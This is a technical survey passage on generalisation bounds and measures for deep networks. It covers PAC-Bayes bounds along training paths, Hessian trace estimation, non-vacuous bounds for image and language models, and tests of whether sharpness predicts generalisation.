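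Hardt, Recht and Singer used this argument in 2016 for learning rates of at most $a/k$ at step $k$. For non-convex losses, their bound on the gap grows with the number of steps $K$ as $K^{\beta a/(1+\beta a)}/n$. After 10,000 steps, $K^{\beta a/(1+\beta a)}$ is 100 if $\beta a=1$ and about 4,000 if $\beta a=9$. Neu and colleagues object that it is hard to ensure a finite Lipschitz constant for the loss of a deep network. These worst-case constants also do not depend on the data, so the bound may be the same for true and random labels.

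Kuzborskij and Lampert made the argument depend on the data in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018). For convex losses, their bound depends on the population loss at the starting weights. For non-convex losses, it depends on the expected curvature there, which can be much smaller than the worst-case smoothness constant. This suggests comparing several starting points before training and choosing a flat one. But a proof based on the curvature at the start has to bound how much the curvature can change during the run, and theirs does so with a Lipschitz constant for the Hessian.

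### Curvature as a change of density

When the starting weights are random, the final weights are random too, even if training is deterministic. *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* (Clerico, Farghly and colleagues, 2022) uses the distribution of starting weights as the prior and the distribution of trained weights as the posterior. Drawing starting weights and training the network gives a sample from this posterior, so the bound covers an ordinary network without derandomisation.

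They first consider gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let $C$ be the training objective, which may include a regulariser, and let $\rho_s$ be the density of the weights at time $s$. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a training time $t$ fixed in advance, their bound implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over both the sample and the starting weights,

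$$L_D(w_t)\le L_S(w_t)+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\left(\ln\frac{\rho_0(w_0)}{\rho_0(w_t)}+\int_0^t\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2C(w_s)\,ds+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\right)}.$$

The integral contains the Laplacian of the training objective, which is its Hessian trace, at every point along the path.

To see where it comes from, imagine many runs on the same sample from different starting weights. For the one-weight objective $C(w)=aw^2/2$, gradient flow gives $w_t=e^{-at}w_0$. All distances between runs shrink by a factor of $e^{-at}$, so the density grows by $e^{at}$ and its logarithm by $at$. With more weights, every direction contributes its own curvature, and the log-density at the moving weights grows at a rate equal to the trace:

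$$\ln\rho_t(w_t)-\ln\rho_0(w_0)=\int_0^t\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2C(w_s)\,ds.$$

A PAC-Bayes theorem for a single draw contains $\ln\big(\rho_t(w_t)/\rho_0(w_t)\big)$ instead of the KL divergence. Substituting the formula for $\ln\rho_t(w_t)$ gives the first two terms in the bound.

Unlike the static trace bound, this bound depends on curvature along the whole path. Negative curvature reduces it, because nearby runs then move apart. The bound also keeps growing after the weights have almost stopped moving. At a minimum with a trace of 100, each further unit of time adds 100 to the integral. With 50,000 examples, the bound becomes vacuous after a time of about 1,000, or 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The posterior is then shrinking towards isolated minima, and a standard PAC-Bayes bound is also vacuous for such a posterior.

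For gradient descent with a finite learning rate $\eta$, each step adds $\sum_j\ln\frac{1}{1-\eta h_j}$ instead, where the $h_j$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. If a direction had curvature $1/\eta$, one step on a quadratic objective would move a line of starting points to one point, and the density there would become infinite. The theorem avoids this by requiring $\eta$ to be at most half the inverse of the smoothness constant. That constant only has to hold in a region that contains the run with high probability. A similar bound holds for SGD, with the Hessians of the batch losses.

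The integral need not grow with the number of weights. For a linear classifier on $d$ fixed random features, with outputs scaled by $1/\sqrt d$ and cross-entropy loss, Clerico and colleagues show that the trace stays bounded as $d$ grows. Momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, is much worse for this method. Each step with momentum $\mu$ shrinks volumes in the joint space of weights and velocities by a factor of $\mu^p$, where $p$ is the number of weights, so it adds $p\ln(1/\mu)$ whatever the curvature. (The paper prints this term with a minus sign, which contradicts its own general theorem.) For a million weights and $\mu=0.9$, 100 steps add about 10.5 million, far more than the density ratio would typically offset.

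Clerico and colleagues' bound holds for individual runs, whereas the mutual-information bounds hold only on average. They left numerical tests of their bound's tightness to future work.

### Predicting the run from part of the data

A continuous density becomes infinite when all runs end at the same point, but on a grid a single point can have positive probability. Luo, Luo and Li, in *Generalization Bounds for Gradient Methods via Discrete and Continuous Prior* (2022), use a grid to handle training that is deterministic or has only the discrete noise of random batches. They randomly choose a subset $J$ of $m$ training examples before training and let the prior depend on it. Their algorithm, floored gradient descent, makes the update

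$$w_k=w_{k-1}-\eta_k\nabla L_J(w_{k-1})-\epsilon_k\,\mathrm{floor}\!\left(\frac{\eta_kg_k}{\epsilon_k}\right),\qquad g_k=\nabla L_S(w_{k-1})-\nabla L_J(w_{k-1}),$$

where $L_J$ is the average loss on the subset, $\epsilon_k$ is the grid spacing, and the floor function rounds each coordinate towards zero. Without the rounding, this is ordinary gradient descent on the full sample.

The prior can reproduce the step on the subset exactly, so only the rounded correction adds to the KL divergence. With high probability, the error rate on new data is at most a constant times the error rate on the other $n-m$ training examples, plus a term of order

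$$\frac{1}{n-m}\left(1+\ln(pK)\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{\eta_k^2\|g_k\|^2}{\epsilon_k^2}\right).$$

We can read the sum as the length of a list of corrections. A weight receives a correction at step $k$ only if its component of $\eta_kg_k$ is at least one grid spacing, so at most $\eta_k^2\|g_k\|^2/\epsilon_k^2$ weights receive one. Specifying one of $p$ weights at one of $K$ steps takes about $\ln(pK)$ nats. The bound requires no smoothness constant and does not restrict the learning rate.

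Luo and colleagues obtained upper bounds on the test error of 2.6% on MNIST and 19.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 11% and 23% for the best earlier bounds they cite. They acknowledge that a very coarse grid would round every correction to zero, in which case training would use only the subset $J$ and the other examples would be a validation set. In their experiments, though, the error on the other examples was close to the training error and well below the test error, so the network had learned from them too.

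The same kind of prior improves bounds for gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to every step. If the prior uses a random half of the sample, the average gradient on that half differs from the full-sample average by order $G_k/\sqrt n$, where $G_k$ is the largest gradient norm of any training example at step $k$. Squaring this difference and dividing by $n$ gives each step a contribution of order $G_k^2/n^2$, multiplied by the squared ratio of learning rate to noise level. If that ratio is constant and the gradients are bounded, this part of the bound shrinks as $n$ grows, provided the number of steps grows more slowly than $n^2$.

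## How are these quantities computed, and how tight are the resulting numbers?

ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so its loss Hessian has about $6.6\times10^{14}$ entries. Storing them as 32-bit numbers would take 2.6 petabytes. But estimating the trace requires only products of the Hessian with a few random vectors, which software can compute without forming the matrix.

### Hessian-vector products and Hutchinson's estimator

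To multiply the Hessian $H$ by a fixed vector $v$, take the loss gradient, form its inner product with $v$, and differentiate the resulting number with respect to the weights:

$$\nabla_w\big(\nabla L_S(w)^\top v\big)=Hv.$$

For example, the loss $w_1^2+w_1w_2+\tfrac32w_2^2$ has gradient $(2w_1+w_2,\;w_1+3w_2)$ and Hessian

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $v=(1,-1)$, the inner product is $w_1-2w_2$. Its gradient is $(1,-2)$, which is $Hv$.

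Hutchinson's estimator draws each entry of $v$ independently as $+1$ or $-1$ and computes $v^\top Hv$. The products $v_jv_k$ average to zero for $j\ne k$, and $v_j^2$ is always 1, so the average of $v^\top Hv$ is the trace of $H$. In the example, $v=(1,1)$ gives 7 and $v=(1,-1)$ gives 3, and their mean is the trace, 5.

The variance of one random-sign probe is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, which is 4 here. Gaussian probes also give the right average, but their variance is twice the sum of all squared entries, which is 30. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, prove an upper limit on the variance that covers both kinds of probe. In this example the limit is 45 for random signs and 75 for Gaussian probes, well above the actual variances.

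Averaging $m$ probes divides the variance by $m$. The number of probes needed depends on how the trace is divided among directions. Suppose the trace is 100 and the probes are Gaussian. If ten directions each have curvature 10, a single probe has a relative standard error of 45%, and reducing this to 4.5% takes 100 probes. If 100,000 directions each have curvature 0.001, a single probe has an error of only 0.45%.

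Each probe takes a forward pass and two backward passes through the data. Running 100 probes on the full training set takes 200 backward passes per example, about as many as a long training run. Researchers therefore often use fewer probes or a subset of the data.

### Measuring Jacobians

The same method gives the squared Frobenius norm of a Jacobian, because $\|J\|_F^2=\operatorname{tr}(JJ^\top)$. If $v$ has one random sign per output, then

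$$\mathbb E_v\|J^\top v\|^2=\|J\|_F^2.$$

One backward pass computes $J^\top v$ for a single vector $v$. For a classifier with ten classes, ten backward passes, one for each output, give the exact norm of $J$. A language model with 50,000 possible next tokens would need 50,000 passes per position, so random probes are the only practical choice.

If the examples in a batch are given independent random sign vectors $v_i$, the expected squared length of $\sum_iJ_i^\top v_i$ is $\sum_i\|J_i\|_F^2$, because the cross terms cancel on average. A single backward pass through the batch therefore estimates the sum of the squared norms, but not the individual norms.

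When a network fits its data exactly under squared loss, the Hessian trace is twice the average squared norm of the parameter Jacobian, but one estimator can be much noisier than the other. In the two-weight network with Jacobian $(3,2)$ and trace 26, the Hessian probes give 50 and 2. The Jacobian estimator gives 13 whichever sign its probe takes, so doubling the result of a single probe gives the exact trace.

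Some bounds, such as Wei and Ma's, need the spectral norm instead. The usual method, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a vector by $J$ and $J^\top$ until it lines up with the direction that $J$ stretches most. The estimate never exceeds the true norm, so using it in an upper bound can make the bound invalid. The exact Frobenius norm is a safe substitute because it is never smaller than the spectral norm. With ten outputs, it is at most $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times the spectral norm.

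### ReLUs, batch normalisation and small batches

The computed Hessian of a ReLU network omits the kinks, as in the five-layer example, and the size of the resulting error depends on the noise. For example, two ReLUs can represent the loss $|w|$. At $w=0.01$ the computed curvature is 0, but adding noise of standard deviation 0.1 to $w$ raises the average loss from 0.01 to 0.08.

One can instead measure the rise in loss directly and divide it by $\sigma^2/2$. In this example, that gives an effective curvature of 14 at $\sigma=0.1$ and 33 at $\sigma=0.01$, so each value holds only for the noise level used.

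During training, batch normalisation subtracts each unit's mean over the current batch and divides by the standard deviation. Each example's output then depends on the rest of the batch, so the loss no longer splits into separate terms with their own Jacobians. After training, the network uses stored averages instead, which changes the derivatives. Suppose a unit computes $wx$ with $w=2$, and the inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In training mode the output is $wx/|w|=x$, so its derivative with respect to $w$ is zero. In evaluation mode the divisor stays fixed at 2, so the derivative is $x/2$. A bound for the deployed network needs the evaluation-mode derivatives. It also has to treat the stored averages as trained weights, because they depend on the training data.

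For networks without batch normalisation, the trace computed on a random subset is correct on average, because the trace of an average is the average of the traces. The largest eigenvalue doesn't have this property. If two examples have Hessians $\operatorname{diag}(2,0)$ and $\operatorname{diag}(0,2)$, each Hessian and their average have trace 2, but the largest eigenvalue is 2 for each example and 1 for the average. Finzi and colleagues saw this effect in a language model with 70 million weights. When they reduced the data from 1% to 0.01% of the training text, the largest eigenvalue grew and more of the spectrum became negative.

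### An estimate is not an upper bound

A single estimate can be far too low even if the estimates are correct on average. The 2×2 matrix with every entry equal to 1 has trace 2, but half of the sign probes give 0. Five probes all give 0 about 3% of the time.

If we know the range of a measured quantity, we can turn a sampled estimate of it into a guarantee. The noisy training error in a PAC-Bayes bound lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 draws of the noise determine it to within 0.048 at 99% confidence, and 100,000 draws to within 0.005. The Hessian trace of a deep network has no such simple limits. Sampling also cannot certify a supremum over all allowed weights, such as the one in the Jensen-gap experiments.

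For curvature at a single set of weights, a proven limit sometimes exists. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, apply a classical inequality to the largest eigenvalue of a $p\times p$ Hessian:

$$\lambda_{\max}\le\mu+\sqrt{p-1}\;\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H^2)}{p}-\mu^2},\qquad\mu=\frac{\operatorname{tr}H}{p}.$$

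For the two-by-two example, this limit is 3.618, which is exactly the largest eigenvalue. In a network with a million weights, the limit can be much looser. If ten eigenvalues are 10 and the rest are zero, it is about 32, roughly three times the largest eigenvalue. If 100,000 eigenvalues are 0.001 and the rest are zero, it is 0.3, which is 300 times the largest eigenvalue.

Omae and colleagues compute both traces by formula for binary classifiers with one hidden layer and a smooth or linear activation. If the traces were estimated randomly, the result would again be only an estimate. Even with exact traces, the inequality bounds the curvature of the training loss at one point, so a generalisation bound needs a further argument about new data.

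### The first non-vacuous bounds

So far, no bound based on measured Jacobians or Hessians has given a proven, non-vacuous value for a deep network at its true sample size. Ju and colleagues used test data to estimate a maximum in their bound, the Jensen-gap experiments needed inflated sample sizes, and Peng and colleagues' bound requires population Hessians. Luo and colleagues' bound is non-vacuous and uses measured gradients, but it covers only networks trained with their modified algorithm.

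Most non-vacuous bounds do not use derivatives. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first such bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained networks on a two-class version of MNIST. Starting from the trained weights, they then minimised a PAC-Bayes bound by adjusting the centre of the noise and a separate noise variance for each weight.

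In earlier work, Langford and Caruana tested how far each weight could move before the training error rose by about 1%. Dziugaite and Roy point out that this doesn't work in a large network, where changing a single weight often has almost no effect. Adjusting all the variances together avoids the problem.

They also used a tighter form of the PAC-Bayes theorem. If $\hat q$ is the average training error of the noisy network and $q$ its average error on new data, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

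$$\hat q\ln\frac{\hat q}{q}+(1-\hat q)\ln\frac{1-\hat q}{1-q}\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{n-1}.$$

For a training error of 3% and a right-hand side of 0.1, this limits the error on new data to about 17%. The simpler square-root form gives 25%.

The resulting bounds on the error were between 16% and 22%, while held-out data gave a bound of about 3%. The bounds apply only to the noisy networks. The minimisation used gradients, but the final formula contains only the noisy training error and the KL divergence. The noisy training error already includes the effect of curvature, so the calculation doesn't need a Hessian or a bound on a Taylor remainder.

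### Large networks without modification

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report bounds for 30 ImageNet classifiers with up to 645 million weights. They divide the input space into $K$ regions and count how many of the $n$ training images fall into each. If region $i$ contains $n_i$ images and $|T|$ regions contain any, their bound on the error rate is

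$$L_D(w)\le L_S(w)+\sqrt{\hat u\ln\frac1{\delta_1}}+\frac{(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\ln(4K/\delta)}}{n}\sum_i\sqrt{n_i}+\frac{4|T|\ln(4K/\delta)}{n},$$

$$\hat u=\frac{\gamma}{2n}+\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\sum_i\Big(\frac{n_i}{n}\Big)^2+\gamma^2\sqrt{\frac2n\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}}.$$

The bound uses $K=200$, $\delta_1=0.04$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma\approx1.03$, for a stated confidence of 95%. The formula depends on the network only through its training error, so for a given division into regions, the bound adds the same amount to every network's training error.

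With randomly placed region centres, it adds 36.7 percentage points. Placing the centres in the feature space of a pretrained network reduces this to 32.0, and clustering the validation images reduces it to 26.5. Even an equal division of the 1.28 million images would add 25.9 points.

For the vision transformer ViT-L/16, which has 304 million weights and a training error of 3.5%, the best bound is 30.0% and the test error is 20.3%. One version of Swin Transformer, another image classifier, has a higher bound, 32.9%, but a lower test error, 15.9%. The bounds put this pair in the wrong order because Swin has the larger training error. For the largest network, a RegNet with a test error of 11.8%, the bound with random centres is 42.2%.

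However, the theorem is false as stated. Suppose we give every ImageNet image a random label from the 1,000 classes. Dziugaite and Roy cite experiments in which deep networks fitted randomised labels almost perfectly. Such a network has near-zero training error and 99.9% true error. The formula still gives at most about 37%, because the images fall into the same regions as before.

One step of the proof wrongly treats the trained network as fixed and the training images in each region as independent draws. Training has fitted the network to those images, so they are not independent of it. This step would be correct for a network fixed in advance, but Hoeffding's inequality would then add only 0.1 points. The reported values are above the test errors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

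Bazinet and colleagues evaluated the same formula on smaller datasets and got error bounds of 86.6% for MNIST and 90.6% for CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error of 90%. A norm-based bound gave $3\times10^8$% and $4\times10^{21}$%, respectively.

Their own method uses a second, simpler network, the surrogate, that already has a good guarantee. Whenever the original network $f$ makes a mistake, either the surrogate $h$ makes one too or the two disagree. Therefore

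$$\Pr[f\text{ is wrong}]\le\Pr[h\text{ is wrong}]+\Pr[f(x)\ne h(x)].$$

Estimating the last term requires new inputs but no labels. On MNIST, the bound was 1.8% for a network with a test error of 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, it was 17.4% for a ResNet18 with a test error of 5.8%. These bounds hold with 99% confidence however the original network is trained, as long as the unlabelled inputs aren't used to train it.

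The surrogate behind these values was trained on a random subset of the labelled images and tested on the rest. With a PAC-Bayes surrogate instead, the CIFAR-10 bound was 28.1%. That surrogate's KL divergence was only about 1.6, because it was trained mostly on images that the PAC-Bayes bound didn't use.

If labels are available, testing the original network directly gives a much tighter bound. Bazinet and colleagues set aside 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement. If the network got 5.8% of those images wrong, an ordinary test-set bound would be about 6.4%. Their method is therefore mainly useful when new inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive.

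They also bounded the loss of two language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative. This loss always stays below 0.18, so 0.18 is the trivial bound. For DistilBERT, the computed bound was 0.059 and the test loss was 0.012. For GPT2, the bound was 0.152, only slightly below the trivial one, and the test loss was 0.010.

### Curvature and rounding in language models

Finzi and colleagues bound the loss of models trained to predict the next token of a text. They round every weight to $b$ bits, which leaves a finite number of possible models to count. For a model with $p$ weights, $n$ training tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, their bound is

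$$R\le\widehat R+\mathcal C\ln V+s\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\mathcal C}+(\widehat R_q-\widehat R),\qquad\mathcal C\approx\frac pn\,b\ln2.$$

Here $\widehat R$ and $\widehat R_q$ are the training losses before and after rounding, and $s$ measures how much the loss varies between tokens. On the left, $R$ is the expected loss of the rounded model when its predictions are mixed with a small amount of uniform guessing. The expectation is over new next tokens in the training contexts, so the bound does not directly cover new documents.

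Training uses compute most efficiently at about 20 tokens per weight, so $p/n=1/20$. For $b=3$, $V=50{,}000$, $s=0.1$ and a loss increase of 0.1 from rounding, Finzi and colleagues calculate that the bound exceeds the training loss by about 1.8 nats per token. A typical training loss of 2 gives a bound of 3.8, which is far from vacuous because guessing uniformly gives a loss of about 11.

They evaluated it on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights, using $b=4$. They left out the largest model because it didn't round properly. At 20 tokens per weight, $\mathcal C\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2\mathcal C}$ add about 1.5 and 0.5 nats regardless of model size. Only the smaller terms fall as the models grow. Their fitted formula for $s$ implies that the variation term shrinks from about 0.28 nats at 70 million weights to 0.14 at a billion.

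The Hessian doesn't appear in this bound, but it helps to explain why rounding costs so little. If the rounding errors are independent with variance $\tau^2$, they raise the loss by about $\tau^2/2$ times the Hessian trace, just as Gaussian noise does. A better method chooses each rounding to compensate for earlier ones. Up to a factor that grows only logarithmically with $p$, its cost is at most

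$$\frac{\tau^2}{p}\big(\operatorname{tr}H^{1/2}\big)^2,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}H^{1/2}$ is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues. The formula assumes that no eigenvalue is negative. For a million weights and a trace of 100, the factor multiplying $\tau^2$ is 0.001 if ten eigenvalues are 10, and 10 if 100,000 eigenvalues are 0.001. In both cases the remaining eigenvalues are zero. Rounding therefore costs much less when the curvature is concentrated in a few directions.

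Finzi and colleagues argue that larger models need fewer bits per weight for this reason. Their formula supports this only if $\operatorname{tr}H^{1/2}$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt p$. From the rapidly decaying spectrum of the 70-million-weight model, they infer only that the trace grows more slowly than $p$, which is too weak to support the claim. If the trace grew like $p^{0.8}$, for example, every tenfold increase in size would require about one more bit per weight. They acknowledge that the rounding method behind the formula takes too much computation to run, and the bound itself uses measurements from a simpler method.

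### Bounds for language models from 2026

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts active dictionary features instead of weights. For GPT-2 Small, it gives a bound of 14.84 bits per token with a calibration size of 200,000, slightly below the 15.62 bits from uniform guessing. With a calibration size of 32,000, the bound rises to 20.11 bits and is therefore vacuous. The bound for Gemma-2B is further below uniform guessing, at 13.60 bits compared with 17.97. Both non-vacuous bounds are about twice the measured loss.

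Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study models trained on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. They first fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, in the usual way. They then train a compressed copy to imitate the fine-tuned model, using very few trainable parameters, each rounded to one of five values. The bound depends on the number of bits needed to describe this update to the original model.

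The answers are random because the model samples each token. To separate this randomness from the choice of update, Zhu and colleagues write each answer as a fixed function of the question, the update and random numbers drawn independently of both. The usual argument for a finite set of models then applies.

The four domains, mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, each had between about 440,000 and 2.5 million training problems. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the compressed model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. In every domain except database queries, accounting for the length of the update's description lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 7 to 8 points. With around 450,000 problems, this reduction corresponds to an update of roughly one kilobyte.

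The guarantee covers the compressed copy, not the fine-tuned model it imitates. Compression itself lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points in these three domains. Testing the fine-tuned model on 4,096 new problems would give a guarantee, by Hoeffding's inequality, only 2 points below its measured accuracy.

The formulas used to compute the following values contain no Jacobians or Hessians. The last column gives the measured loss where no test result is available.

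| Bound | Network and task | Sample size | Value | True error or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | noisy networks, two-class MNIST | up to 60,000 | 16–22% | about 3% |
| Than and Phan (proof invalid) | ViT-L/16, ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 30.0% | 20.3% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | convolutional network, MNIST | 43,200 labelled, 10,800 unlabelled | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 36,000 labelled, 9,000 unlabelled | 17.4% | 5.8% |
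| Finzi and colleagues | typical language model, worked example | 20 tokens per weight | 3.8 nats per token | training loss about 2 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* | GPT-2 Small | 200,000 (calibration) | 14.84 bits per token | measured loss 7.37 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* | Gemma-2B | 200,000 (calibration) | 13.60 bits per token | measured loss 6.43 |
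| Zhu and colleagues | compressed Qwen3.5-4B, four domains | 438,908 to 2,544,390 | accuracy guaranteed to within 6–11 points | measured accuracy, 6–11 points higher |

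## Do Jacobian and Hessian measures predict which networks generalise?

A vacuous bound can still track the generalisation gap, as Bartlett and colleagues' measure did for AlexNet. Than and Phan's formula can give values below 100%, but it cannot rank two networks that both fit their data perfectly.

A generalisation measure is a number that should be larger when a network's generalisation gap is larger. Researchers compute it for many trained networks to test whether it predicts the gap, which is a separate question from whether it gives a proven bound. Some measures are bounds with their constants removed, and others have no supporting proof.

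### How to test a ranking

The usual score for a measure is Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$, which is the number of pairs of networks the measure puts in the right order, minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking has $\tau=1$, a reversed one has $\tau=-1$, and guessing gives about 0. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

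Suppose we train four networks with two depths and two batch sizes:

| Network | Depth | Batch size | Generalisation gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 32 | 2% | 20 |
| B | 4 | 512 | 4% | 10 |
| C | 8 | 32 | 6% | 40 |
| D | 8 | 512 | 8% | 30 |

The measure orders four of the six pairs correctly, so $\tau=(4-2)/6\approx0.33$. It misorders A and B, and C and D, the only two pairs that differ in batch size alone, so its positive score comes entirely from depth.

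Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, therefore change one hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training) at a time. They compute $\tau$ within each group of networks that differ only in that setting, and then average the results. In the example, this gives 1 for depth, $-1$ for batch size and 0 overall. In their data, a measure that ranked networks by depth alone, with ties broken at random, would have $\tau=0.362$ over all pairs, but only 0.11 after this averaging.

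*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects that averages hide failures. It groups pairs of experiments into environments, such as all pairs that change the width in a particular way, and scores a measure by its result in its worst environment. By this standard, the measure in the example fails completely because it is always wrong about batch size.

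### Convolutional networks

Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They varied seven hyperparameters and compared how well 40 measures predicted the generalisation gap. Sharpness measures were the best predictors overall. Many norm-based measures correlated negatively with the gap, and the product of spectral norms had a very strong negative correlation. Gradient noise and the speed of training also had some predictive value.

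Even the measures that performed best overall were far from reliable. Two that combined sharpness with the weight norm scored 0.360 and 0.398 after averaging, which corresponds to ordering roughly 70% of network pairs correctly. Removing the weight norm hardly changed the result.

Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments from the same two datasets. Every measure had at least one environment in which it was wrong about every pair, so none did better than chance by the worst-case criterion. This criterion is harsh because one bad environment outweighs any number of good ones. *Position* (2025) also argues that many generalisation measures are fragile.

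A measure can reliably predict good generalisation without causing it. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates the classes with the smallest possible weights. The norm of those weights reflects how hard the data are to separate, and it appears in a valid bound. But the norm is informative only when the weights come from the usual training method, because doubling them after training doubles the norm without changing any prediction.

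### Transformers and fine-tuned models

The networks in both studies were small by today's standards. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) studied transformers in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They scaled each change to a weight by the weight's size, which removes the effect of rescaling layers or units. Their main measure was the largest rise in training loss when every weight could change by up to a small fraction of its size, 0.2% in the ImageNet experiments. They mostly compared this measure with the test error instead of the generalisation gap.

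For 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative. With normalised class scores, the measure separated networks trained with dropout or a similar technique from those trained without it, but the two groups did not differ consistently in test error.

They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Sharpness did not predict which versions had the lowest ImageNet error. On three altered versions of ImageNet, including one made of sketches, the flatter models did consistently worse. This may be because a larger learning rate leads to flatter minima but also changes the pretrained features more, and the original features work better on unfamiliar images.

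For language models, Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 copies of BERT that an earlier study had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed. Their errors on ordinary test sentences were almost equal, so a weak correlation there means little. But on one set of deliberately misleading sentences, the errors ranged from 45% to 95%, and the correlation still did not exceed 0.04.

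To control for architecture, dataset size and incomplete training, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the measure and $-0.36$ for another. For the transformers, it was $-0.68$ when the class scores were not normalised.

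"A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization" suggests that no single definition of sharpness may work for all data. It gives the example of a linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights, $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. With suitable scaling, average-case sharpness at a perfect fit is proportional to $\sum_i|\beta_i|$, and worst-case sharpness to the largest $|\beta_i|$. Average-case sharpness therefore ranks the coefficients $(1,0,0,0)$ as flatter than $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, because their sums are 1 and 2, while worst-case sharpness ranks them the other way, because their maxima are 1 and $\tfrac12$. If only a few inputs matter, average-case sharpness is the better guide to generalisation. Even so, in an experiment with 200 such models and sparse data, its rank correlation with generalisation was only about $\tau=0.8$.

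### Large noise instead of curvature

In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the size of the changes made to the weights matters more than how the curvature is summarised. Like Andriushchenko and colleagues, they scaled these changes to each weight's size. They trained at least 48 networks in each of twelve settings with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay and momentum, and kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01.

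The table shows the percentage of pairs that each measure puts in the wrong order in eight of the settings. Random guessing would get 50% wrong. "Large noise" is the average rise in training loss after adding Gaussian noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of half the weight's size. The output norm is the size of the class scores on a fixed set of images, after subtracting each image's mean score.

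| Setting | Hessian trace | Large noise | Output norm | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 55.4% | 13.3% | 25.7% | 14.0% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 21.2% | 24.1% | 18.2% |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 63.4% | 19.1% | 16.2% | 36.4% |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 46.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 46.0% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 11.2% |
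| WideResNet without batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 58.1% | 46.3% | 29.1% | 41.9% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 84.8% | 26.6% | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| Vision transformer without layer normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 39.4% | 32.0% | 17.2% | 54.0% |

The trace does worse than chance in six of the eight settings. For the vision transformer, it ranks 84.8% of pairs wrongly ($\tau\approx-0.70$), so preferring the sharper network would work much better. The large-noise measure does better than the trace in every setting, but only slightly better than chance for the WideResNets without batch normalisation.

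Noise half the size of a weight is far too large for a second-order expansion to be accurate. These results therefore support measuring the noisy training loss directly, as Dziugaite and Roy did for their non-vacuous bounds, rather than estimating it from the Hessian trace.

They also fit the transformer results of Andriushchenko and colleagues better than it first seems. For the vision transformer, the large-noise measure got 55.3% of pairs wrong when computed for the single worst direction, but 26.6% when averaged over random directions. Andriushchenko and colleagues concentrated on the worst case, although they report similar failures for average-case measures.

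Cheng and colleagues' main proposal is to use two measures together and predict only when both agree. For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, large noise and the output norm were wrong about only 1.5% of the pairs on which they agreed. Part of this improvement comes from leaving out the difficult pairs. Two measures with independent errors of 19.1% and 16.2% would both be wrong in about 4.4% of the cases where they agree. The observed 1.5% is lower, so the measures seem to complement each other.

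### Training loss and confidence

One likely reason for the trace to rank networks backwards is that two-class cross-entropy multiplies the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian by $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. When $q$ is close to 1, both this factor and the loss are approximately $1-q$. If two networks have the same parameter Jacobians but training losses of 0.01 and 0.0001, the first has a trace about 100 times larger. The trace then mostly measures how long or how aggressively each network was trained.

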